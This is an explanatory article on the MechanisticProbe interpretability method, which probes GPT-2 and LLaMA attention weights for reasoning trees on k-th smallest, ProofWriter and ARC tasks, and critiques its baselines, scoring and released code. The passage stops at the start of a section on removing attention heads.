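# MechanisticProbe: recovering reasoning trees from language model attention patterns

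## The question and the three reasoning tasks

MechanisticProbe is a method for testing whether a language model works through the steps of a problem internally before it answers. It tries to rebuild the correct derivation from the model's attention weights, which are numbers that measure how much the model draws on each part of its input. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li et al., 2023) introduced the method and applied it to OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA. The paper, by researchers at ETH Zürich and other institutions, appeared at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing.

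It is hard to tell from a correct answer how a model arrived at it. On a poster about the work, Hou and colleagues give the example of a logic puzzle about neighbours, their sports and their pets. Asked who has cats, the model correctly answers "The Mexican". It may have reproduced the solution from its training text. It may have used a shortcut, some surface pattern that happens to go with the right answer in puzzles of this kind. Or it may have combined the clues one after another. The poster calls models that rely on recall or shortcuts "retrievers" and contrasts them with "reasoners". It is still useful to distinguish recall from shortcuts, because testing a model on new problems can rule out recall but not a shortcut that works on all of them.

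The difference matters in practice because a model that depends on recall will fail on cases that were not in its training data, and nobody will know in advance which cases those are.

Hou and colleagues study only questions that the model answers in a single token (a word or piece of a word), without first writing out a chain of reasoning. Any reasoning steps must therefore occur while the model computes that token. They examine the model's internal computation instead of varying the questions and watching how the answers change. They argue that good test questions for that approach take a lot of work to construct, and that its conclusions carry over poorly to other tasks and models.

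### Attention weights and probes

A language model first splits its input into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then revises these lists in a series of layers, 12 in the GPT-2 used here and 32 in the LLaMA. Within a layer, attention determines how much information each token's list takes from the list of each other token. In both models, a token can use information only from itself and the tokens before it.

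Hou and colleagues use the sentence "Zurich is located in Switzerland" as their illustration. If each word counts as one token, a model that has processed "Zurich is located in" predicts the next token from the last one, "in". In some layer, "in" might draw on "Zurich" with an attention weight of 0.6, on "is" with 0.1, on "located" with 0.2 and on itself with 0.1 (these figures are invented). Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights a token gives to itself and the others add up to 1. A layer performs this operation several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Each head has its own weights, so another head in the same layer might put nearly all its weight on "located".

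A large attention weight on "Zurich" is only a clue to how the model finds the country, because it shows where information came from but not what the model did with it. There are also too many weights to inspect by eye, since LLaMA computes millions of them for an input of 100 tokens.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input or the task from a model's internal values. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The researcher labels a set of texts with the property, runs the model on them, and trains the probe to predict the labels from the resulting internal values. If the probe is accurate, researchers usually take this as evidence that the model has learned the property.

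The probe has to be a simple classifier for its success to be evidence about the model. A large neural network with plenty of training data might learn to work out the labels from the model's internal values, even if the model had not done the reasoning. Hou and colleagues want a probe that cannot learn the reasoning task on its own, so they chose a method that does little more than compare each new case with the most similar labelled ones.

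Hou and colleagues say they were inspired to apply such a probe to attention by earlier work that predicted grammatical structure from attention patterns. If attention can show which words in a sentence belong together, it might also show which premises support a conclusion.

### Reasoning trees

Looking for reasoning steps requires defining them, so Hou and colleagues assume that a tree can represent the correct derivation for each question. The input contains statements, each of which is a number, a fact or a rule. The useful statements are those that appear in the tree, and the rest should be ignored. The starting statements are the leaves and have height 0. Statements that enter at the next step have height 1, and so on. The depth of the tree is its greatest height.

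Suppose the task is to find the third smallest number in the list 41, 7, 93, 18, 25. One way is to pick out the three smallest numbers, 7, 18 and 25, and then take the largest of those. The reasoning tree follows these two steps. Its leaves, at height 0, are 7, 18 and 25, and its root, at height 1, is the answer, 25. The tree has depth 1, and 41 and 93 are useless. The number 25 is both a leaf and the root, which is a little odd because the scheme is supposed to give each statement one height. In the released code, *MechanisticProbe* (2023) by Hou and colleagues, the file src/stask/probe.py gives the k-th smallest number both labels. Telling the heights apart in this task therefore means identifying the answer among the k smallest numbers.

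The other example is a question in the style of ProofWriter, a collection of small logic problems in English. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) shows a problem whose facts include "Charlie is blue", "Charlie is big", "Erin is young" and "Dave is white". Its rules include "If someone is blue then they are kind" and "Kind people are young". The example question is whether Charlie is kind. The answer is true, which follows from the fact that Charlie is blue and the rule that blue people are kind. The fact is the leaf, at height 0, and the rule is at height 1 because it is applied to the fact. Everything else in the problem is useless for this question, including the other things that are true of Charlie.

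The conclusion, "Charlie is kind", has no height because every node in the trees that Hou and colleagues use for ProofWriter is a statement from the input. Tafjord and colleagues do include conclusions in their own proof diagrams. For a proof with one fact and one rule, the released code (src/utils.py in *MechanisticProbe*) likewise assigns values only to the input statements, 0 to the fact and 1 to the rule. So in a tree like Charlie's, the height of a useful statement shows whether it is a fact or a rule.

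Each tree in the study may have several leaves, but it has only one node at each height above 0. Knowing which statements are useful and the height of each is therefore enough to draw the whole tree.

### The three tasks

**The k-th smallest element.** The model receives a list of 16 numbers and has to output the k-th smallest, for some fixed k between 1 and 8. (Above 8, the task is the same as finding one of the largest numbers, which is the same problem in reverse.) Hou and colleagues gave this task to GPT-2 and used only numbers that it encodes as a single token, so each statement is one token. The input contains only the list, so the model has to learn which position in the ranking to report from finetuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Each k therefore has its own finetuned GPT-2. Hou and colleagues trained each one on about 0.98 million random lists and made sure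 it answered more than 90% of the test lists correctly.

The code in *MechanisticProbe*'s src/utils.py draws each number at random from a pool of 512 and allows repeats. About one list in five contains a repeated number, which makes the ranking slightly ambiguous but does little harm. There are 512 to the power of 16 possible lists, a 44-digit number, so a model trained on a million lists has practically no chance of seeing one of them again in the test. The model therefore can't solve this task by recalling whole answers and must use some procedure, though not necessarily the one in the tree.

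In **ProofWriter**, the model receives facts, rules and a sentence, and has to output whether the sentence is true or false. A program generated the problems from templates, and each comes with a proof that provides the reasoning tree. Hou and colleagues tested two forms of LLaMA 7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The first, 4-shot LLaMA, had no further training and received four solved examples in its prompt before the question. They finetuned the second on the task, changing only its attention parameters. They chose four examples based on test results. With no examples in the prompt, LLaMA was right about half the time, no better than guessing. With four it reached about 80% on the easiest questions, and with eight it fell back to about 54%.

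The authors also removed questions with more than one annotated proof. For the probing, they kept only trees of depth 0 and 1, about 70% of the total, because longer proofs often allow several orders of reasoning. A depth-0 question is about something already stated in the facts, so the model only has to look it up.

The cleaning may have made it possible to answer the questions without reasoning. In the version of ProofWriter that the released code loads, Tafjord and colleagues count anything the facts and rules don't prove as false, and they allow no negative facts or rules with negative conclusions, so only positive sentences, such as "Charlie is kind", can be proved. The file src/utils.py in *MechanisticProbe* drops every question that lacks a proof, along with every proof that relies on something being unprovable. By those definitions, the remaining questions are either positive sentences,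 which are all true, or sentences containing "not", which are all false. A model could answer all of them correctly by checking for the word "not", without using the facts or rules. If the published experiments used the same filters, high accuracy on ProofWriter is by itself very weak evidence of reasoning, and the case that the model reasons has to rest on the probe's results.

**The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC)** consists of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, with four options each. The original dataset has no reasoning trees, so Hou and colleagues took theirs from a later dataset, *STREET* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2023). *STREET* pairs 1,840 ARC questions with step-by-step explanations from the earlier EntailmentBank dataset, and adds to the input the facts that each explanation needs. One example asks which event occurs on a daily cycle. The input supplies three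 facts: the sun rising or setting occurs once per day, the sun setting is a kind of event, and the sun rising is a kind of event. Together these support the intermediate conclusion that the rising and setting of the sun is the event that occurs once per day, which leads to option A, "The Sun rises and sets."

Hou and colleagues report probing results for the 1,008 questions with trees of depth 1 or 2. They considered this too few for finetuning, so they used only 4-shot LLaMA on ARC. Unlike in the task with random lists, a model could recall the answer here. For example, a model trained on ordinary text about the sun could choose option A without using the three facts.

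ARC also differs from the other tasks in what counts as a statement, at least in the released code. In *MechanisticProbe*, src/utils.py lists the question, the answer options and the intermediate conclusions as statements alongside the supplied facts, and src/rtask/arc_probe.py feeds the whole list to the model. In the example about the sun, the useful statements would be the three facts and the conclusion drawn from them, and the useless ones would be the question and its four options, so there would be no irrelevant facts to rule out. The model would not have to derive the intermediate conclusion, since it is already in the input.

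### The hypothesis

Hou and colleagues suppose that a language model which solves such problems implicitly contains a tree resembling the correct derivation. The definitions above make this idea precise enough to test. If the model follows the reasoning tree, its attention weights should show which statements are useful and the height of each useful statement in the tree. For the list 41, 7, 93, 18, 25, a probe given the attention weights but not the numbers should be able to separate the second, fourth and fifth positions from the other two, and then identify the fifth as the answer.

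## How attention weights become a probing score

For a list of 16 numbers, GPT-2 computes a 16-by-16 grid of attention weights in each of the 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. That makes 36,864 entries, although nearly half are always zero because no token can attend to a later one. Hou and colleagues reduce these to 12 weights per number, called the simplified attention, before giving them to any classifier. The probe's findings therefore depend on what this reduction keeps.

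### Simplifying GPT-2's attention

Hou and colleagues keep only the last token's attention weights, because the model predicts its answer from that token. That leaves 12 × 12 × 16 = 2,304 weights. In this task the last token is also a number in the list, so one of the 16 weights in each head is the token's attention to itself.

This discards all attention between the earlier tokens. If the seventh token took in information from the third, and the last token then drew on the seventh, the probe would register only the second transfer. By the upper layers, each token's list of values also holds information from many other tokens, so a large weight on the position of the number 25 may reflect that information rather than the number itself.

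Hou and colleagues looked at the full attention for k = 2 to check that little is lost by keeping only the last token's weights. They always put the smallest number at position 8 and the second smallest at position 12, and removed the 40% of heads that focused most on fixed positions. Most tokens attended to both numbers in the lower layers and to the second smallest in the upper layers. The last token's weights show the same pattern. This is reassuring, but the check covers only one value of k and relies on judging a plot by eye.

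Hou and colleagues then average the weights over the 12 heads, which leaves 192 weights, or 12 per number. The average doesn't show how the weight was distributed across the heads. If one head puts a weight of 0.96 on a number and the other eleven put none on it, the average is 0.08, the same as if all twelve had put 0.08 on it. The researchers list this as a limitation because heads can have different functions, and they expect it to matter most in models with few layers and many heads.

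The released code for *MechanisticProbe* also divides the 192 weights by the largest one (in src/stask/probe.py). For the list 41, 7, 93, 18, 25, each number would become a row of 12 weights, one per layer. The rows don't contain the numbers or their positions in the list.

### Extra steps for LLaMA

In LLaMA's tasks, a statement such as "Charlie is blue" takes up several tokens, and the probe needs one row for the whole statement. Hou and colleagues therefore combine the weights between all the tokens of a statement and all the tokens of the question. For layer l, head h and statement i, the formula is:

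A_cross(l, h)[i] = max over question tokens j of ( mean over tokens i′ of statement i of A(l, h)[i′, j] )

Each question token gets one average weight on the statement, and Hou and colleagues keep the largest of these averages for the statement. They average over the statement because a maximum would not distinguish statements that share many words. They take the maximum over the question because it separates statements better when the input is long.

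The released code applies the formula's two operations in the opposite order, which can change the result. Suppose one question token puts weights of 0.4 and 0 on the two tokens of a statement, and another puts 0 and 0.4 on them. The formula gives 0.2, while src/rtask/proofwriter_probe.py in *MechanisticProbe* gives 0.4.

LLaMA's simplified attention uses a maximum that can come from any word of the question, not just the last token, and the probe's input does not show which word it came from. A strong link between "kind" in the question and "kind" in a rule therefore counts as much as an equally strong link from the last token, where the answer appears.

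The last step removes layers that LLaMA doesn't need for the task. Starting from the top layer, Hou and colleagues switched off attention one layer at a time and left it off if the total loss of accuracy stayed below 5%. A layer without attention still revises each token's list but can't move information between tokens. They removed 13 of the 32 layers for 4-shot LLaMA on ProofWriter, 15 for 4-shot LLaMA on ARC, and 18 for the finetuned model on ProofWriter. Accuracy fell by about 2%. The probe therefore receives 19, 17 or 14 weights per statement, respectively.

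Hou and colleagues describe the 13 excluded layers as the top ones, but the exclusion list in the released code (src/rtask/proofwriter_probe.py) does not include the 20th or 29th layer. The code still runs all 32 layers while collecting the attention weights, and only omits the excluded layers' weights from the probe's input.

The removal test keeps the layers that accuracy depends on, which may not be the layers where reasoning happens. If a model can answer the ProofWriter questions by checking for the word "not", it can still score well after losing layers it normally uses for reasoning.

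### Why the method does not add up attention across layers

Earlier researchers dealt with the problem of information mixing between tokens by chaining the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each input token ends up in the last token's final vector. Hou and colleagues decided against this method because, in a model whose tokens draw only on earlier ones, the first token would dominate the estimate.

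Their argument supposes that every weight a token can give is at least some small number ε. The first token can draw only on itself, so its content never changes. Every other token takes at least a fraction ε of its new content from the first token in each layer. The share that comes from anywhere else therefore shrinks to at most 1 − ε of what it was. After L layers, the first token's share is at least

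1 − (1 − ε)^L

which approaches 1 as the number of layers grows.

The lower bound on the first token's share approaches 1 slowly as layers are added. With ε = 0.01, it guarantees a share of about 11% after GPT-2's 12 layers and about 28% after LLaMA's 32, and it would take 230 layers to guarantee 90%. For LLaMA, ε can't be much larger than 0.01, because each token's attention weights add up to 1. If they are spread over 100 tokens, the smallest can't exceed 0.01, so the bound can guarantee at most 28% for inputs of that length. For GPT-2's inputs of 16 numbers, the maximum is 54%, which would require perfectly even weights.

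The first token may still dominate in practice, since a model can give it far more than the minimum, but the proof does not show that this happens in models of this size. Keeping each layer's weights separate avoids the problem whether or not the bound is tight, but it leaves the mixing uncorrected.

### Two classifiers instead of one

Predicting a whole tree at once is hard for a simple probe, so Hou and colleagues split the job. Write A for the simplified attention, G for the reasoning tree and V for the set of useful statements in it. Then

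P(G | A) = P(V | A) · P(G | V, A)

The probability of a tree given the attention is the probability of its set of useful statements multiplied by the probability of their arrangement given that set. One classifier labels each statement as useful or useless, and another labels each useful statement with its height in the tree.

Hou and colleagues report the two results separately and don't multiply them. The height classifier receives the statements that are useful according to the annotated tree, even if the usefulness classifier would have missed them. The probe could therefore score well on heights without being able to recover the tree from scratch, because it might not be able to identify the useful statements itself. The classifiers also treat each statement separately, so the probe isn't required to choose exactly three numbers when k is 3, or exactly one answer.

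Heights would not be enough to recover the tree if it had several nodes at some height above 0. In a proof with four facts, two rules at height 1 and a final rule at height 2, for example, the heights would not show which facts go with which of the two rules. With a single node at height 1, all the facts that enter at that step must lead to it. A tree of depth 2 can still be ambiguous, because a fact might enter only at the second step. For ARC, src/utils.py in the released code attaches every such fact to the first step.

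Both classifiers use the nearest-neighbour method, which has no parameters to train. To label a new row of weights, the classifier finds the labelled rows most similar to it and takes a vote among their labels. The released code uses eight neighbours and counts closer ones more heavily.

The classifier is even more limited in one respect than Hou and colleagues describe. The GPT-2 code in src/stask/probe.py turns 1,024 test lists into 16,384 rows. To test for usefulness, it labels 15,872 rows using only the other 512, the equivalent of 32 lists. It then swaps the two groups and averages the results. A classifier with so few examples and no access to the numbers is unlikely to have learned to rank them by itself. If it succeeds, the attention weights must already separate the useful numbers from the rest quite clearly.

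Some of the height labels for LLaMA are wrong. When a ProofWriter rule needs two facts, src/utils.py in the released code keeps only the first connection in the proof. The second fact then gets height 1, the same label as the rule, instead of height 0.

### From accuracy to S_P1 and S_P2

Hou and colleagues use macro F1 because plain accuracy would be misleading here. When k is 2, only 2 of the 16 numbers are useful, so a classifier that labelled every number useless would be right 87.5% of the time. For each class, F1 combines precision (the share of items given that label that belong to the class) with recall (the share of items in the class that are given the label). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. The classifier that always answers "useless" gets an F1 of 93.3% for the useless class and 0 for the useful one, so its macro F1 is about 46.7%.

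The probe might do better than that without the model having learned anything, for example because the position of a number affects its attention weights in any network of this design. Hou and colleagues therefore also run the probe on a randomly initialised model, which has the same structure but has had no training. Both probing scores measure the improvement over that baseline:

S_P1 or S_P2 = (F1 − random F1) / (1 − random F1)

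S_P1 uses the F1 score for usefulness, and S_P2 uses the F1 score for height. A score of 0 means the model's attention is no more informative than the random model's, and a score of 1 means the classifier makes no mistakes.

For k = 2, the usefulness F1 is 96.77% for the finetuned GPT-2 and 48.60% for the random one. The improvement is 48.17 points out of a possible 51.40, so S_P1 is 0.937, or 93.7 on the percentage scale that Hou and colleagues report. The random model's F1 is barely above the 46.7% from always answering "useless", so its attention contains almost no information about usefulness.

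Hou and colleagues give the range of both scores as 0 to 1, but the formula allows scores below 0. For GPT-2 before finetuning, the height F1 at k = 7 is 51.11%, compared with 51.75% for the random model, which makes S_P2 about −1.3 on the percentage scale. The published table lists this as "< 1". A slightly negative score like this is best read as noise around zero.

Applying the formula to the other raw scores for GPT-2 gives the published values to within rounding, except for two S_P2 values. For the pretrained model at k = 5, the formula gives 1.4, but the table lists 13.81. For the finetuned model at k = 7, the formula gives 94.9, but the table lists 91.56.

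The raw height scores for GPT-2 are inflated. The k-th smallest number carries both height labels, so src/stask/probe.py in the released code makes two binary predictions for each useful number, whether it is among the k smallest and whether it is the answer. The first is always true because the height classifier receives only useful numbers, and this adds 50 percentage points to every F1 score. This explains why the random model reaches 73.18% at k = 2. At k = 8 it reaches 50.54%, which corresponds to an F1 of about 1% for finding the answer. The extra 50 points raise both scores in the formula equally and cancel out, so S_P2 is unaffected.

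### Whether the random baseline is a fair comparison

The normalisation works only if the code processes the random model in the same way as the model under study. For GPT-2, the released code passes the random, pretrained and finetuned models through the same function. But for LLaMA, the scripts src/rtask/proofwriter_probe.py and src/rtask/arc_probe.py process the random model differently from the model under study in three ways.

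| | Random LLaMA | 4-shot LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling over the question's tokens | mean | maximum |
| Layers passed to the probe | all 32 | 19 for ProofWriter, 17 for ARC |
| Solved examples in the prompt | none | four |

Taking the maximum, changing the number of layers and adding four examples could each change the F1 even if the model had learned nothing. Hou and colleagues chose the maximum because it separates statements better, and it might do the same for a random model. The number of layers matters because a nearest-neighbour classifier counts every layer when it compares two rows, so uninformative layers can obscure informative ones. Adding four examples lengthens the prompt and spreads each token's attention over more text. It isn't clear whether the combined effect makes the baseline too low or too high, so the difference between the two F1 scores does not isolate what LLaMA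 learned in training.

The mismatch matters most where that difference is small. On ProofWriter problems with 24 statements, the usefulness F1 is 53.25% for 4-shot LLaMA and 48.40% for the random model, so a modest shift in the baseline could remove much of the difference. On ARC the difference is more than 45 points, which is far too large for a modest shift to remove.

The published experiments may have used a better-matched baseline than the released scripts do. At least for ARC, the scripts can't be exactly what produced the published results. In a tree of depth 1, src/rtask/arc_probe.py gives every useful statement the same height label, so any model, random or trained, would get a perfect height F1, but the published scores are well below that.

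The released scripts never run the finetuned LLaMA, so its pooling method is uncertain. The function that processes the random model is named "ft_analysis", which suggests that Hou and colleagues wrote it for the finetuned model. If they used it for both, they also applied mean pooling to the finetuned model, which could explain part of any difference between its scores and those of 4-shot LLaMA.

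Even a perfectly matched random model would be a weak control. It has learned nothing about language, so comparing against it can't show how much of a score comes from general language skills, such as matching a word in the question to the same word in a statement. On ProofWriter, a stronger control would be LLaMA without examples in its prompt, which has those skills but answers no better than chance. Hou and colleagues report the equivalent for GPT-2, by probing it before finetuning, but not for LLaMA.

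## What the probe found in GPT-2 and LLaMA

GPT-2 gave the clearest results. Before finetuning, it never found the k-th smallest number, and the probe recovered little of the tree from its attention. After finetuning, both probing scores were high for every k that Hou and colleagues tried. The table shows the scores for three values of k, where 100 is perfect.

| | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
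| Accuracy before finetuning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy after finetuning | 99.42% | 93.38% | 91.29% |
| S_P1 before | 5.88 | 24.15 | 22.30 |
| S_P1 after | 93.71 | 87.54 | 78.73 |
| S_P2 before | 20.65 | 1.4 | 1.06 |
| S_P2 after | 98.05 | 88.17 | 93.93 |

The S_P2 of 1.4 before finetuning at k = 5 is the value recalculated from the raw F1 scores, not the published one.

GPT-2's attention already depended slightly on the size of the numbers in the list before finetuning. In layer 11, the largest number often received a little more weight than the others. This probably explains why S_P1 before finetuning is higher at k = 5 and k = 8 than at k = 2. A rough sensitivity to size helps separate the smaller half of a list from the larger half, but not pick out the two smallest numbers.

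The pattern after finetuning doesn't depend much on which parameters the training changes. For k = 2, Hou and colleagues also finetuned one GPT-2 by changing only its attention parameters, and another by changing only the parts of each layer that process each token separately. These models reached 99.3% and 94.1% accuracy, with attention patterns and probing scores close to those of the fully finetuned model. A third model, finetuned by changing only the bias terms (constants added within each layer), reached 76.8% accuracy and had somewhat different probing scores.

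The high S_P2 is weaker evidence for the tree than it looks. The answer is always one of the numbers in the list, so a model can output it by attending strongly to that number and copying it. A model could do this however it found the number, for example by comparing every number with all the others to get its rank. S_P1 is more informative, because a model that had already ranked every number would not obviously have to single out the k smallest.

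### The order of the two steps

To see where in GPT-2 the two steps happen, Hou and colleagues ran the probe on the first layer alone, then on the first two, and so on up to all 12. S_P1 is high within the first few layers and then rises slowly. S_P2 does not become high until layer 10. They conclude that the lower layers find the k smallest numbers and the upper layers choose the answer from them.

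Each of these scores uses all the layers up to a given one, so the curves show when the probe can read information, not when the model computes it. A layer's attention weights depend on the output of earlier layers. If the last token's attention in layer 10 distinguishes the answer from the other numbers, the output of layer 9 must already differ between them in a way that makes this possible.

The curves can mislead in two other ways. The nearest-neighbour classifier treats all layers equally, so a faint signal in layer 8 could get lost among the weights of the seven layers before it. A signal from the early layers also stays in the probe's input, so S_P1 would remain high even if the upper layers attended to none of the small numbers except the answer. Heat maps of the average attention are better evidence because they show each layer separately. In them, the lower layers focus on the k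 smallest numbers and the upper layers on the k-th smallest, which supports the order that Hou and colleagues propose.

### Lists of 64 numbers

Hou and colleagues then made the task harder by finetuning GPT-2 on lists of 64 numbers, with k from 1 to 32. As k increased, accuracy fell smoothly from nearly 100% to about 15%. S_P1 stayed above 30, but S_P2 dropped to 0 at around k = 20. The researchers take this to mean that GPT-2 performs the two steps in sequence and that the second step fails first. Larger versions of GPT-2 performed better at high values of k, so the point of failure depends on the model's size as well as the task.

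The difference between the two scores may come partly from the probe. At k = 20, only one useful number in 20 is the answer, compared with one in two at k = 2. The classifier labels a number as the answer only if most of the weight among its nearest neighbours belongs to answers. When answers are this rare, a weak signal may never produce that label, and S_P2 falls to about 0. S_P1 is less vulnerable to this because 20 of the 64 numbers are useful.

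GPT-2 seems to retain some information that the probe misses. Its accuracy is at least 15% even where S_P2 reaches 0, whereas a model that knew the 20 smallest numbers and guessed among them would be right only 5% of the time.

### LLaMA on ProofWriter

For LLaMA, the two scores diverge. These are the results for ProofWriter questions of depth 1, where the answer requires one rule:

| Statements in the input | Model | Accuracy | S_P1 | S_P2 |
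|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4-shot | 95.12% | 44.83 | 93.34 |
| 4 | finetuned | 100% | 48.14 | 96.22 |
| 12 | 4-shot | 90.53% | 26.23 | 77.58 |
| 12 | finetuned | 100% | 32.70 | 93.45 |
| 24 | 4-shot | 86.13% | 9.39 | 80.32 |
| 24 | finetuned | 100% | 17.33 | 94.42 |

Hou and colleagues don't explain why the accuracies for 4-shot LLaMA are higher than the 78.3% they report for depth-1 questions as a whole.

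S_P1 falls steeply as the number of useless statements grows, while S_P2 stays near 80 or above. Hou and colleagues say that the finetuned model always has higher probing scores than 4-shot LLaMA, and they infer that finetuning makes LLaMA follow the reasoning tree more clearly. The finetuned model does score higher at depth 1, but at depth 0, where the model only has to find a stated fact, its S_P1 is 49.08, compared with 57.21 for 4-shot LLaMA, even though the finetuned model is more accurate.

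Some of the fall in S_P1 would occur even if the probe's error rates stayed the same, because useful statements make up a smaller share of the total. A probe that catches 80% of the useful statements and wrongly flags 10% of the useless ones has an F1 of 84% for the useful class when two of four statements are useful. When two of 24 are useful, false positives outnumber true positives and F1 drops to 55%. With the published random baselines, that would lower S_P1 from about 60 to about 51. The actual fall is much larger, so the useful statements must also become harder to distinguish by their attention weights.

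The finetuned model fits least well with the claim that LLaMA follows the reasoning tree. With 20 statements it still answers every question correctly, but its S_P1 is only 15.84. Its raw macro F1 is 55.73%, and labelling every statement useless would score about 47%, so its F1 for the useful statements alone is probably below 20%.

One explanation is that the relevant information lies outside the simplified attention. For example, if the question is whether Charlie is kind and the facts come before the rules, the tokens of "If someone is blue then they are kind" can draw directly on "Charlie is blue". The question then only needs to attend to the rule. The fact would appear useless in the probe's input, which contains only the attention between the question and each statement. Averaging over the heads could also hide a few heads that focus on the right statements.

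Alternatively, the model may get the answers another way, such as by checking for the word "not". The finetuned model answers every depth-2 and depth-3 question correctly, which this shortcut would allow if the experiments used the filters in the released code. Perfect accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses the shortcut, since a model that had learned to reason well could also achieve it. But if it does, its S_P2 of about 94 can't be evidence that it reasons its way to the answer.

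Hou and colleagues also examined 4-shot LLaMA layer by layer. S_P1 levels off at layer 2, while S_P2 keeps rising until the middle layers. When they scored the two heights separately, the probe could identify statements at height 0 from layer 2, but statements at height 1 only in the middle layers. They conclude that LLaMA selects the useful statements first and then builds the next level of the tree.

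Layer 2 is very early for a model to have identified the facts it needs. To select "Charlie is blue" over "Charlie is big", it has to connect the question to the fact through the rule about blue people. But information has moved between tokens only once before the model computes layer 2's attention weights. Matching names is much easier and would exclude facts about Erin and Dave. The modest S_P1 at this layer is at least as consistent with name matching as with reasoning.

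### Heights or sentence types

S_P2 might not measure reasoning on ProofWriter at all. In a depth-1 proof, facts have height 0 and rules have height 1, so the height classifier only has to distinguish facts from rules, apart from some wrong labels in the released code.

Facts and rules differ in ways that don't depend on the question. "Charlie is blue" is short and names someone, while the rule about blue people is longer and contains "if" and "then". In *MechanisticProbe*, src/rtask/proofwriter_probe.py also puts all the facts before all the rules. The fact also shares the word "Charlie" with the question, while the rule shares "kind". A trained language model's attention probably reflects some of these differences whether or not the model is reasoning.

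Classifying height is so easy in problems with only two statements that the raw F1 is 100% even for the randomly initialised LLaMA. The formula for S_P2 then divides zero by zero, so the published score of 100 for both forms of LLaMA does not show an improvement over this baseline.

With four or more statements, the random model's height F1 is between 44% and 55%, which is close to chance. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, that the probe can infer the statements' heights from their order in any network. It is much weaker evidence about a trained model, which has learned to respond to words like "if" and a random model has not.

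Hou and colleagues report no test of whether S_P2 reflects sentence type. A simple control would be to train the same classifier to tell useless facts from useless rules, which have no height because they aren't in the tree. If the classifier separated them as well as it separates the useful ones, there would be no reason to attribute the high S_P2 to reasoning. If it did much worse, the score would have to depend on something specific to the useful statements. The control would need no new attention measurements, since the released code already computes a row of weights for every statement.

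### LLaMA on ARC

On the science questions, the probe identifies useful statements almost perfectly and does less well on heights.

| Depth of the tree | Accuracy of 4-shot LLaMA | S_P1 | S_P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.32% | 97.49 | 61.73 |
| 2 | 55.41% | 96.49 | 53.40 |

Guessing among the four options would give 25% accuracy, so LLaMA does much better than chance but still gets over 40% of the questions wrong. A model can therefore have a near-perfect S_P1 and often answer incorrectly.

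The ARC questions are not especially hard when a model is given the necessary facts. Ribeiro and colleagues finetuned T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, to write out the reasoning steps and then the answer. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly but produced the complete annotated reasoning for only 17.1%, on a strict test that counts small deviations as errors.

The very high S_P1 probably has more to do with the input, which in the released code includes the question, the options and the intermediate conclusions as statements. The benchmark by Ribeiro and colleagues requires a model to generate the intermediate conclusions itself. The *MechanisticProbe* code instead looks up every node of the tree in the list of input statements, and would stop with an error if a conclusion were missing.

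The question and options also appear twice, because src/rtask/arc_probe.py adds them again at the end as the question to be answered. The probe measures attention from this second copy. In the example about the sun, all of the useless statements and none of the useful ones repeat text from the question. Trained language models often treat repeated text differently from new text, so the probe could get a high S_P1 by detecting the repetition. The random model hasn't learned to respond to repetition, so subtracting its score wouldn't correct for this.

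The intermediate conclusion causes a similar problem for S_P2. In the same example, LLaMA could attend to the conclusion differently because it is the last statement before the second copy of the question, or because it resembles the correct option. If the published experiments also supplied the conclusion, the S_P2 scores of 62 and 53 are not evidence that LLaMA derived it from the facts.

The layer results for ARC resemble those for ProofWriter. For trees of depth 1, S_P1 levels off at layer 2 and S_P2 rises until the middle layers. Repeated text could explain why S_P1 levels off so early here, since recognising a repeated word takes very little computation.

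### Why the ProofWriter trees stop at depth 1

Hou and colleagues left out longer ProofWriter proofs because their trees can be ambiguous. In their example, the question is whether Erin is white. The useful statements are the fact "Erin is cold", a rule that cold people are rough, and a rule that rough people are white. The annotated tree starts with the fact, applies the first rule to conclude that Erin is rough, and then applies the second to conclude that she is white.

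A model could equally well combine the two rules first, inferring that cold people are white, and then apply this to Erin to get the same answer. This order gives the statements different heights, with the fact moving from height 0 in the annotated tree to height 2. If LLaMA reasoned in this order, the probe would count its attention as a failure to follow the tree even though the reasoning was correct. Hou and colleagues don't know which order LLaMA uses, so they kept only depths 0 and 1.

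Even when a proof has only one rule, a model could use the statements in more than one order. It could start from "Charlie is kind", look for a rule about who is kind, and then check whether Charlie is blue, using the rule before the fact. The annotated height reflects how the rule and the fact fit together in the proof, which may not be the order in which a model looks for them.

Because of the depth limit, the study tests very little of what people usually mean by "multi-step reasoning". On ProofWriter, LLaMA either looks up a fact or applies a single rule, so it never has to derive one conclusion from another. The ARC trees go to depth 2, but the released code supplies the intermediate conclusions, and the study leaves out 832 questions with deeper trees. Only the GPT-2 task clearly has a step that uses the result of an earlier one, and it has just two steps.

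Hou and colleagues report no probing scores for the longer ProofWriter questions, though LLaMA's accuracy on them suggests that they would have been a valuable test. For 4-shot LLaMA, accuracy drops only from 78.3% at depth 1 to 74.6% at depth 3. If the model applied each rule successfully with a fixed probability and guessed whenever a step failed, an accuracy of 78.3% on one-step proofs would imply a success rate of about 57% per step, and accuracy on three-step proofs would be about 59%. Real errors may not be independent, but the small drop is hard to explain if LLaMA mostly works through the rules one at a time. It is easier to explain if many answers come from a cue that doesn't depend on the length of the proof.

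## Whether the models use the trees that the probe finds

A probe can find information that a model never uses. Some of GPT-2's attention heads focus on fixed positions in the list, for example, so a probe could probably work out a number's position from the attention weights. But a number's position has no bearing on whether it is the k-th smallest, and removing many of these heads has little effect on GPT-2's answers. The reasoning tree that the probe finds might likewise be a by-product of some other way of finding the answer.

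Hou and colleagues raise this objection and report three further tests. They removed attention heads from GPT-2, compared LLaMA's accuracy with its probing scores, and checked how LLaMA's accuracy changed when they altered a statement it didn't need to answer the question.

### Removing attention heads from GPT-2

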